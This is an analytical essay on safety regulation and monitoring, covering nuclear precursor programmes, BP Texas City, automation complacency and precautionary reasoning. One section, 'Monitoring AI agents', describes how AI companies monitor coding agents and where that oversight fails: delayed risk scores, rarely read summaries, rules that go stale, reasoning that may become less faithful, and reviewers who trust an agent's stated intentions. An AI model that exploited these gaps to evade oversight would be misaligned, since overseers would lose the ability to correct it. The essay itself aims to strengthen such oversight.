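Public trust could also weaken if a regulator often changed its mind, because passengers may take "provisionally safe" to mean "possibly unsafe". The 737 MAX case suggests that withdrawing approval too slowly can damage trust as well. Both effects are hard to measure. A regulator could reasonably avoid the word "provisional" in public as long as the approval had all five parts.

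A more serious objection is that a promise to review the evidence later can excuse weak evidence at the start. The Ministry of Defence's ASEMS manual allows a project to pass a milestone with incomplete safety information if it adds temporary limits on use. The manual warns against rushing that decision under pressure to reach the milestone, and notes that several limits might interact and reduce safety.

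A rough test of whether the initial evidence is sufficient is how much harm could occur before anyone responds. If hospitals use a new pump 100,000 times before its first review, and it causes an overdose once in 10,000 uses, about ten patients will have been overdosed by then. A trigger that withdrew the pump after the first overdose might spare most of the others. But the approval would still have exposed the first patient to a risk that better testing might have found, and where a single failure would be irreversible, withdrawing approval afterwards would be too late.

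Burton and McDermid offer regulators three options when no standard fully covers a new automated vehicle. They can restrict its functions or where it operates until existing standards apply, accept other measures that achieve equivalent safety, or prohibit it. Only the second relies on monitoring to make up for doubts that remain at approval. They also describe a British proposal for a separate "in-use regulator" to track accidents after deployment. The advantage of separation is that officials would not have to declare their own earlier approval a mistake.

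Another objection is that people who can revise a standard can also lower it. Kelly and McDermid list weakening the requirement as one possible repair to a damaged safety argument. This is sometimes right, as when Sizewell B's backup system justified a less demanding target for its software. But NASA also came to accept damaged O-rings by weakening its requirements, and AI developers have been accused of lowering their standards when revising safety policies they wrote for themselves.

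### Should loosening a rule need stronger evidence?

High stakes alone do not justify the common view that regulators should demand stronger evidence for loosening a rule than for tightening one. Suppose that closing a plant for a year costs £100 million and an accident would cost £10 billion. On expected cost alone, the plant should close if its yearly chance of an accident is above 1% and reopen if it is below 1%. The high cost of an accident explains why the threshold is as low as 1%, but the threshold is the same for closing and reopening.

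A better justification is that the pressure usually comes from one side. An operator that saves money when a rule is relaxed can keep asking. If reviewers have a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to an unsafe request each year, and each decision is independent, the chance that they agree at least once in ten years is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If stronger evidence reduced the yearly chance to 1%, the ten-year chance would fall to about 10%. Unnecessary restrictions are more likely to attract complaints, because they burden the operator every day.

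Evidence for loosening a safety limit is easier to misread than evidence for tightening one. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) considers an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. To get more aircraft through, the airport might let it stray further from the centreline or wait longer before switching the system off. If the target is for aircraft to run off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations, the risk could rise tenfold and the airport could still go years without an incident. Staff might then relax the next safeguard for the same reason. A good record after the change is therefore weak evidence for making it permanent. Simulations or tests that could have shown the looser limits to be dangerous would be better evidence.

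If the rule were applied without limit, regulations would accumulate, because adding one would always be easier than removing it. The British nuclear taskforce complained of a similar "layering caution upon caution". Emergency restrictions should therefore have expiry or review dates too, especially when a regulator imposed them on little evidence. The 787 and the 737 MAX both returned to service after design changes, although the 737 MAX took 20 months.

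Some changes are neither clearly looser nor clearly tighter. A railway might replace a human lookout with a sensor that is more reliable in fog but sometimes misses small objects. Burton and McDermid discuss the French principle that a new system should be, overall, at least as good as the one it replaces. This test suits such changes, but an improvement on average could still leave some people in more danger.

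If the reactor computer's new worst-case time had been six seconds, its operator might have asked to raise the five-second limit to seven. That could be safe if the original limit was stricter than the reactor needed. The regulator should then ask people who do not know the computer's result to analyse afresh how quickly the reactor must shut down. If they arrived at seven seconds, the change would have a reason independent of the operator's need for it.

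## Can continuous monitoring counter complacency?

A regulator can withdraw a mistaken approval in time only if someone sees evidence of the mistake. Accidents in high-hazard systems are too rare to supply that evidence, so operators look for smaller, more frequent signs that a safeguard is weakening. Good monitoring shows people these signs before any accident has happened, which should make it harder for them to become complacent.

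### Signs before an accident

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator is meant to show that safety is weakening before an accident occurs. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires developers to use "safety performance indicators" to keep checking whether their safety case is still valid (*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024). These can be leading or lagging. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives an example of a leading indicator, the number of times a single sensor channel fails to detect a pedestrian. Ride quality would not qualify as a safety performance indicator because it has nothing to do with safety.

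Each indicator tests a particular claim, much as in a dynamic safety case. Koopman (2021), an engineer who helped develop the standard, divides the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians into three parts: it detects them, it steers around those it detects, and it stops if it cannot steer around them. If the indicator for one part gives a bad reading, engineers can see which part of the argument is failing.

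An invented example shows how much sooner a leading indicator can give warning. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 pedestrians a day, each vehicle has three independent sensor channels, and each channel misses one pedestrian in 100. The vehicle fails to see a pedestrian only if all three channels miss. Then a fault doubles the miss rate of one channel:

| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
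| Misses by that channel | 100 a day | 200 a day |
| Misses by all three channels | one every 100 days | one every 50 days |

Engineers who compare the channels could notice the fault within a day, but if they waited for complete misses, they might need a year or more to be confident that anything had changed. The leading indicator works here because the channels fail independently. If fog blinded all three at once, the count for one channel would be a poor measure of the danger, and the engineers would need to count joint misses separately.

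UL, which publishes UL 4600, says the standard does not set a level of acceptable risk or any pass mark. The developer therefore has to decide which indicator reading is bad enough to act on. So far there is little public evidence on whether these indicators prevent accidents.

### Near-accidents at American nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has much longer experience with precursors, which are events that share some of an accident's causes and can warn of it. In September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. Operators brought the plant under control. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the core partly melted.

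A review group had already advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1978 to analyse such events systematically. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, just after the accident. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, points out that the programme had an unusual advantage because the law already required plants to report safety failures, and NRC inspectors stationed at every plant would notice if a plant failed to report one.

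NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Reviewers discard about 85% of the reports as unimportant, and analysts assess the rest. If an event could itself have started an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, they estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. If a safeguard was merely out of action, they estimate how much this raised the chance of core damage during that time. An event normally counts as a precursor if the estimate is at least one in a million.

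A simplified calculation shows what this adds to an accident record. Suppose a plant loses grid power. Each of its two diesel generators independently fails one time in 50, and if both fail, the operators have a one-in-20 chance of not restoring power in time. The chance of core damage is:

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 50,000

If one generator was already out for repair, the chance is:

1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 1,000

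The remaining generator will probably start in either case, and the accident record will then look the same. But disaster was 50 times more likely in the second case. Some real events were far more dangerous. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around a wall seal and started a fire that disabled all the emergency core cooling for one reactor. The NRC's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 40%.

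The programme's first study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. Analysts used these to estimate that severe core damage would occur about once in 430 reactor-years, roughly 46 times as often as the Reactor Safety Study had predicted. The estimate fell to about once in 6,000 reactor-years for 1980 and 1981, after changes that followed the Three Mile Island accident.

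Part of that fall could be due to how analysts chose and modelled the events. Sattison thought the methods had changed too much for the reports to show an overall trend in risk. The NRC is more confident that safety has improved significantly since 1969, although it says precursors should be only one input to such a judgement.

More recent figures show that a low precursor count can obscure a recurring problem with particular equipment. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) identified ten precursors in 2024 and 74 in the decade from 2015, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Yet six of the ten in 2024 involved an emergency diesel generator or its ventilation, and generator failures accounted for 16 precursors in three years, equalling the record set in 1990–1992. A manager would need to look at the causes as well as the total to know what to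 inspect.

The count is also a poor measure of danger, because two of the 74 events, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The NRC takes the lack of any rising trend as a sign that its oversight is working, but with so few events this is weak evidence. At about seven precursors a year, chance alone typically moves the annual count up or down by two or three. A rise of a quarter in the underlying rate over the decade would have added fewer than two precursors a year, and the analysts would probably not have detected it.

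### The chance of noticing a warning

Suppose that 30 precursors come before an accident and that staff notice each one with probability 0.1. If they notice or miss each one independently, the chance that they notice at least one is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Even inattentive staff would then probably get a warning. But a single cause, such as a manager who discourages reports or a sensor installed in the wrong place, may hide all the precursors. If that cause is present nine times in ten, the chance of noticing anything is 10%, however many precursors there are. If the hazard has no precursors, the chance is zero.

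Operators seldom know which of these situations they are in. Suppose they give a 60% chance to independent precursors, 30% to a shared cause that hides them, and 10% to a hazard without precursors. Their overall chance of a warning is:

0.6 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 61%

Training staff to be twice as likely to notice each precursor raises the figure only to about 66%. Removing the possibility of a shared cause instead, so that the precursors become independent, raises it to about 86%. Opening a second route for reports, outside the control of the site's managers, would therefore help more than telling everyone to be more alert.

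People also have to act on what they notice. NASA's engineers saw damaged O-rings for years and came to accept them through the normalisation of deviance. If staff notice one precursor in ten and act effectively on one in ten of those, the chance that they ever act effectively on any of the 30 is about 26%, compared with 96% if they act effectively on every one they notice. The NRC found that inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting known problems were the most likely causes of the riskiest precursors its inspectors had identified. Davis-Besse appears seven times on the NRC's list of the most serious precursors, and its latest entry, from 2002, is the most recent for any American plant.

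### Watching the wrong measure

On 23 March 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), found that managers had concentrated on personal safety, such as preventing falls, and had given very little attention to process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reports the view of Carolyn Merritt, who had recently retired as the board's chair, that the injury figures had given a misleading picture of process safety.

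A growing danger may not show in the results, as with the small airline that cut its maintenance. Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a 1% yearly chance of a major explosion. A campaign against falls then halves the injuries, while neglected maintenance triples the chance of an explosion. The refinery still has a 97% chance of getting through a year without an explosion, and if it does, the managers can report a great improvement in safety.

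The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety in the US, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. A CSB investigator said it had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. An outside inspector adds little protection if it relies on the same misleading measure as the company.

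The CSB recommended that BP's senior executives monitor leading and lagging indicators of process safety. Five years after Texas City, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons From 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored* reports that BP and the rig's operator, Transocean, had again focused on measures such as worker injury rates. SHP's *Process-safety oversights highlighted in Deepwater and Texas City* (2012) reports the CSB's preliminary finding that trade associations and US regulators had also put too much weight on injury data.

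These investigations show that a site can have a good injury record and still be seriously dangerous. They cannot show how much relying on injury rates raised the risk, because the CSB did not compare the two sites with similar ones that also relied on injury rates but never exploded. The industry has since adopted standards for process safety indicators, which the CSB lists among the improvements after Texas City. Progress was slow, however. The board closed its recommendation to the American Petroleum Institute only in October 2022, after accepting an alternative to its original request (CSB, 2022).

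### People who watch reliable machines

Even when an organisation measures the right thing, a person may have to watch for failures in an automatic system. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people do this. Forty participants used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer looked for faults in the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any it missed. After about 20 minutes, participants whose computer's reliability stayed constant were much worse at catching these faults than those whose computer alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

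In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Each ten-minute period had 16 faults. In the constant groups, the computer caught the same number in every period, either 14 or nine. In the variable groups, it alternated between 14 and nine. After the first 40 minutes, participants in the variable groups caught more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while the detection rate in the constant groups stayed low.

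Surprisingly, the two constant groups did not differ significantly, although the computer missed more than three times as many faults in one as in the other. The computer's steady behaviour, rather than how seldom it failed, seems to have made people less watchful. When the researchers switched off the automatic fault detection for the last 20 minutes, the constant groups improved but did not catch up.

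The researchers had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, so participants may have neglected the monitoring partly because they were following instructions, although both groups had the same instructions. When Parasuraman and colleagues had people only watch for faults, they detected faults very efficiently, whatever the computer's reliability, so the problem in these experiments was partly that other tasks competed for attention. A computer that misses one fault in eight is also far less reliable than most safety equipment. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could matter even at 99% reliability, but the experiment did not test this.

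A check by a complacent person can still be better than none. Suppose a machine misses one fault in 100, and an alert person would catch 80% of those while a complacent person would catch 30%. The pair would miss one fault in 500 with an alert person and about one in 140 with a complacent one. Both are better than the machine alone, but a safety case that assumed an alert person would understate the rate of missed faults by a factor of 3.5 if the person was complacent.

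The same weakness appeared on a public road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path.

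The board also blamed Uber for failing to protect against complacency among its drivers. The company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the drivers. Participants in the laboratory monitored well when they had no other task, but their sessions lasted only half an hour. A driver who has little to do for a whole shift may start looking at something else.

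Rare targets are also harder to find. In a laboratory study that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. When targets are rare, "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, so people tend to give it sooner. If the same is true of people who monitor for signs of danger, they will become more likely to miss a fault when one occurs as other safeguards make faults rarer.

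### Checking that the monitoring works

Real weapons are rare in airport baggage, so screening software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener notices. This gives screeners something to find and lets supervisors measure how often they miss. If a screener finds all of 30 planted weapons, the 3/n rule puts their miss rate for similar weapons at no more than about one in ten.

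Planted signals are especially useful against a shared cause. In the example of the 30 hidden precursors, a planted warning sent by the same route would go unanswered nine times out of ten, and whoever planted it would then know that the route was blocked. However, a picture added at the screen tests the screener but not the X-ray machine. Screeners may also learn to recognise the fakes, and planted signals cannot include threats that nobody has imagined.

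Drills and equipment tests serve the same purpose for safeguards that seldom operate. In 1974 operators at the Turkey Point plant in Florida tested three emergency pumps while the reactor was running, and none of them started. Two had the same fault, overtightened packing. Ordinary operation had not revealed the problem because it had not required the pumps. A 24-hour test at the Waterford plant in Louisiana revealed one of the ten precursors of 2024 when a diesel generator failed.

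Tests and maintenance can also create danger, as the candle at Browns Ferry did. At the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in May 2024, an operator mistakenly closed a valve on one of two cooling systems while the other was out of service for planned maintenance, leaving the reactor without either for four minutes. The NRC judged the safety significance very low, but the incident is still a reason to test redundant safeguards at different times and only as often as the information gained justifies the risk.

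Independent reviewers help most if they use different evidence and have no stake in the original approval. When the NRC moved its precursor programme to its research office in 1998, the commissioners stressed that the work should remain independent of licensing. Reviewers also need to see what the monitoring missed, which they cannot learn from a log that contains only alarms. Salako and Muhammad describe an American trial of vehicle warning systems that recorded data and video continuously, so analysts could identify missed alerts as well as false ones.

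An alarm is harder to ignore if someone must record a decision before work can continue. Requiring this is practical only if false alarms are fairly rare. Suppose one operation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 90% of dangerous operations but raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 safe ones. It will average about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones per 100,000 operations. More than 99% of its alarms will be false, so staff will probably learn to dismiss them.

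The operator could send ordinary alarms to a reviewer and have a few severe ones stop the operation unless a named person gives a reason to continue. These stops would not depend on the reviewer's vigilance, but the person allowed to override them could still become complacent. The operator could check for this by planting severe alarms.

### Monitoring AI agents

Developers of frontier AI now face these problems with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little human oversight between steps. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to AI companies' disclosures. OpenAI says that it uses another AI model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the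 review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, automated layers of monitoring come first, and people read roughly 30 summaries a week.

Even with 99.9% coverage, the monitor would catch just under half of dangerous actions if it recognised only half of those it saw. Its risk score is also delayed, so a reviewer may already have approved the code when the score arrives. People can still correct a mistake then, but may be too late to prevent its effects. Thirty summaries a week come to about 1,500 a year. If one in 1,000 described something dangerous, readers would see only one or two such cases a year and, like airport screeners, would have difficulty spotting something they rarely see.

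Monitoring can also become less effective while its coverage stays the same. When a developer introduces a new model, the monitor applies rules suited to the old one until someone updates them. Agents also add to the code and tests that reviewers use to judge what is normal, so an agent's consistent mistakes can gradually become part of the standard. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning as it works. In 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities warned that future training methods could make this reasoning harder to read or less faithful to what the model is doing.

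Human review has a similar weakness. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and Help Net Security reports that reviewers tend to accept the stated intention. Developers could ask reviewers to judge the code before reading the explanation. Published safety frameworks also name nobody with the power to pause or restrict a model, so it is unclear who would act on a serious finding. A company may have assigned that power internally, and the Oxford and SaferAI researchers acknowledge that they worked only from public descriptions. They suggest that companies publish summary indicators and give the full data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

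The same analysis warns that developers may remove monitoring rules that have never found anything. Each removal can look sensible because it leaves less to check. But suppose a rule is meant to detect an event that happens once in ten years on average. Even a perfect rule would have about an 82% chance of raising no alarm in its first two years, so two years without an alarm are weak evidence that the rule is useless. Before deleting it, an engineer could safely simulate the event in a test environment. If the rule raised an alarm, that would be a good reason to keep it. If it did not, the developer would have found a gap in its monitoring that deleting the rule would have hidden.

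## How should decisions be made when the harm could not be undone?

Monitoring and provisional approval depend on people being able to correct a mistake once they find it. Engineers have made aircraft and rockets safer largely by operating them, observing what goes wrong and fixing it. The two 737 MAX crashes, for example, led to design changes that protected later passengers. But this approach doesn't work if the first failure destroys everything a fix could have protected.

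In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call harm that cannot be undone "ruin", after the gambler who loses all his money and can no longer play. Evidence of ruin always arrives too late to prevent it. Smaller accidents may give a warning first, as near misses with nuclear weapons did, but a hazard may have no such precursors.

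The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every act is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly matters. A loss therefore justifies special caution only if it is serious as well as permanent. Permanence is also a matter of degree, since people can often replant a felled forest at some cost.

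### Expected value

The usual starting point is to multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability and choose the option with the best total. Defenders of this rule value its consistency. Suppose a government can spend £10 million either on road safety, which would save ten lives, or on removing a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 5,000 people. The second option saves five lives on average, so a government that chose it because catastrophes are frightening would accept five more expected deaths.

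Under this rule, irreversibility matters because it makes the loss larger. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small chance of it could outweigh a large ordinary benefit.

Sunstein thinks this can miss part of what people mean by an irreversible loss. Someone who mourns an extinct species does not regard the loss as equivalent to any sum of money. This objection doesn't settle what a government should choose, but it is a reason to describe such a loss separately instead of only counting it in a total.

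The simplest version of the rule also has a practical weakness, because it compares acting now only with never acting and leaves out the option of waiting until more is known.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made the classic case for counting the loss of a future choice against an irreversible decision. As Sunstein recounts, they imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Officials who preserve the forest can still allow logging if they later find that the forest has little value, but they cannot undo logging once it has happened.

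Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known option value, or sometimes quasi-option value. Fisher later gave three conditions for it: the costs or benefits are uncertain, time may reduce that uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest whose future value may turn out to be high or low. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if its value is high and 60 if it is low, while developing it later is worth 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to learn the forest's value and then making the better choice is worth 230 on average.

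Now suppose that developing the forest immediately would be worth 210. Waiting would still be the best choice, at 230, and its option value would be 20, the difference between 230 and the value of the next best choice. A comparison that left out waiting would favour development over permanent preservation, by 210 to 190.

The forest example assumes that waiting always reveals the answer, but a delay to a dangerous project may reveal nothing. Suppose that going ahead now would gain 10 but carries a 1% chance of a flaw that would cost 800. Waiting would cost 2 and would reveal the flaw, if there is one, with probability d. The team would then abandon a flawed project and go ahead otherwise. The two choices are worth:

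Acting now: 10 − 0.01 × 800 = 2

Waiting: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (1 − d) × (10 − 800) − 2 = 7.9d

Waiting is better than acting now only if 7.9d is more than 2, so d must exceed about 0.25. A delay certain to reveal any flaw would be worth 7.9, nearly four times as much as acting now, while one that taught the team nothing would be worth zero.

If people could repair the damage and limit the total loss from the flaw to 50, the team should instead act now and fix the flaw if it appears. Acting now would then be worth 9.5, while waiting would be worth at most 7.9.

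Sometimes only the dangerous activity can supply the missing knowledge. An early safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider relied on Hawking radiation, a predicted effect that, Johnson notes, the collider itself might confirm. Waiting for confirmation without running the machine could therefore have taught physicists little. They learned more from observations of dense stars. A pause in AI training, such as the six-month pause that many scientists called for in an open letter in March 2023, would also need a plan for learning something.

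The theory has limits too. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reports that Arrow and Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, proved in 1974 that the prospect of learning favours delay when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the investment. Later economists doubted that the result held widely for more complicated choices, but Narain and colleagues found that it did and considered the exceptions they examined unusual. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, which arises when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

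There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world. In safety decisions, too, a careful estimate of option value may matter less than getting the main costs and benefits roughly right.

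### Precautionary principles

People who favour precaution worry that nobody will have good probabilities to put into these calculations. The mildest version of their principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. It states that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) calls weak versions like this sensible but criticises stronger ones.

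Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, bases his own version of the principle on option value. He proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. He cites the American judge Richard Posner, who regarded modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as buying an option to slow global warming more cheaply in future. How much to pay depends on the details, so the principle still leaves room for weighing costs.

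*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) adds a companion principle for possible catastrophes, which favours precautions against the worst case. The paper gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss adds to expected costs. Politicians may delay without good reason because they would pay for precautions now, while the benefits would come long after they leave office. Some dangers also have no known probabilities.

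Taleb and colleagues go much further and would forbid an action that might cause global ruin unless its supporters could show with near-certainty that it was safe. They argue that people who find a small risk of ruin acceptable once will find it acceptable every time, by the same reasoning. If each use of a technology carries a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, 50,000 uses make ruin more than 99% likely.

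Taleb and colleagues also argue that destroying an entire system is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the rest can recover from the smaller loss. They treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit could justify any real chance of it.

This strict rule applies only to harm that could spread through a whole system. It does not forbid crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else to die. Taleb and colleagues would also judge small-scale nuclear power by its costs and benefits, because they expect the damage from an accident to stay local. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

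Their calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If engineers could halve it after each use, starting from 1%, the total chance of ruin would stay below 2%, however long they continued. They would have to find these improvements without a catastrophe to learn from. The argument is therefore strongest against people who repeat a dangerous activity without learning anything new about it.

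The case against modified crops is weaker, because a plant's ability to spread does not show that it could destroy an ecosystem. Taleb and colleagues reply that analysts can tell whether a risk is systemic without knowing exactly how the harm would happen. Their argument lets the principle cover dangers that nobody has foreseen, but it makes it hard to prove that a new crop is safe enough.

### When the worst losses dominate

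Expected-value calculations can also fail for extreme events. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that a small chance of catastrophe can dominate the economics of climate change. Weitzman (2011) described the problem as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages. Larger disasters are less likely, but if their probability falls slowly enough, they can still account for most of the risk.

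An invented example compares two hazards. Each row shows a loss ten times larger than the one above it:

| Loss | Expected loss if the probability falls 100-fold each time | Expected loss if the probability falls tenfold each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 | 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

The total for the first hazard stays below 1.12 however many rows one adds, while the total for the second grows without limit because every row adds another 1. Economists call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, as it does for the second hazard.

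Scarce data can make the tail fatter. An analyst who has seen only a few decades of a changing climate does not know how widely its effects could vary, and so should treat extreme outcomes as more likely than if the range were known. Weitzman thought that people could never learn enough to remove this exposure to extreme outcomes completely. He also argued that it could outweigh discounting, the usual practice of giving less weight to losses in the distant future.

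Weitzman called his result the "dismal theorem". When its conditions hold, the expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. In a draft paper, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) stressed that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which concern both the form of the uncertainty and how strongly society dislikes risk. He developed this reply in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011).

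The possible loss may also have a ceiling, because humanity cannot lose more than everything it has. The expected loss is then finite, but it still depends on the height of the ceiling, which nobody can observe. For the second hazard in the table, a ceiling of one million gives an expected loss of 4, while a ceiling of one trillion gives 10.

The most useful idea for safety work in Weitzman (2011) is that an analyst who studies only moderate accidents may leave out most of the risk. A team with limited time might do better to find out how quickly the probabilities fall as accidents become more severe than to refine its estimates for ordinary accidents.

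### How much evidence justifies an investigation?

The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Hospitals investigate many chest pains that turn out not to be heart attacks, because missing a real one could kill the patient. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong evidence to avoid convicting innocent people.

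In the worked example, suppose the team could pay 2 for an investigation certain to reveal any flaw. If the flaw would cost 800, the investigation is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above about one in 400. If the flaw would cost 800,000, a thousand times as much, that threshold falls about a thousandfold, to about one in 400,000.

Price wrote in response to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings of human extinction from AI as fearmongering. He argued that the journal could not have had enough expertise to be so confident. In his view, people who want to dismiss such warnings carry the heavier burden of proof, because a false reassurance would do so much harm.

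He also suggested a standard for AI that could threaten the whole species. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he offered commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths, before counting the loss of future generations. The comparison is hard to apply because one "flight" for AI could mean one new model or a whole year of operating thousands of them.

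The obvious objection is that tiny probabilities could then dominate every choice. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens a vast disaster unless his victim gives him money. The victim thinks he is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can keep enlarging the threatened disaster until even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify paying.

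Price calls the mugging objection reasonable and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. He does not think the objection applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection but does not show that the claimed probabilities are right. Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides, but his principle requires only that the pessimists' concern be credible enough to investigate, even if it may be wrong.

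Expert judgement is harder to rely on when the experts have ties to the project, as the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider did. Johnson reports that John Ellis, one of CERN's leading theorists, called its safety reviews "a foregone conclusion" but accepted that the community was entitled to a demonstration that the safety arguments were valid. An expert who warns against their own project may therefore deserve more weight than one who defends it.

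The objection is also weaker when a response costs little. A credible mechanism for harm might justify paying three physicists for a year to look for a flaw, even if it would not justify closing a laboratory.

### When caution is also dangerous

Sunstein's main criticism of precaution is that it can forbid the measures it seems to require. A government worried about climate change might replace coal with nuclear power, which brings its own risk of irreversible harm. If the government must avoid every such risk, it can neither build the reactors nor keep burning coal.

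Treating ruin as an infinite loss makes this problem worse. Suppose engineers could build a system to deflect asteroids, but someone might misuse it to direct one at the Earth. Building it and not building it would both carry some chance of ruin. Both choices would then have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation could not rank them.

A defender of precaution could answer that the engineers should choose whichever option has the lower total chance of ruin. That would settle the asteroid case if they could estimate both chances. But if avoiding ruin always comes first, lowering its chance by one in a trillion would justify giving up any number of ordinary lives. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by treating some risks as practically zero, such as natural variations that the Earth has survived trillions of times. They also advise removing the source of a danger instead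 of adding a new intervention against it. This advice is useful for dangerous technologies but doesn't help with asteroids, because nobody can remove their source.

Delay can also harm people, who may die while a useful technology is unavailable. In the worked example, waiting caused a loss of 2. If such deaths raised that loss to 8, waiting would be worth 7.9d − 6. Even if the delay were certain to reveal the flaw (d = 1), waiting would be worth only 1.9, slightly less than the 2 from acting now.

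The debate over golden rice shows how strongly people disagree about such decisions. Scientists modified the rice to provide a precursor of vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin harms many poor people. Taleb and colleagues compare using the threat of famine to promote modified crops with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They add that people can get vitamin A in other ways, such as from fortified food. But fortified food helps malnourished children only if it reaches them, and whether it does could vary by country.

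Caution can also cause irreversible losses. A patient may die while waiting for a drug to be approved. A country cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions if warming proves mild, but it may be unable to reverse the damage if it waits and warming proves severe. Sunstein concludes that the right choice depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. He judged that the possible damage from climate change justified greater investment in reducing emissions.

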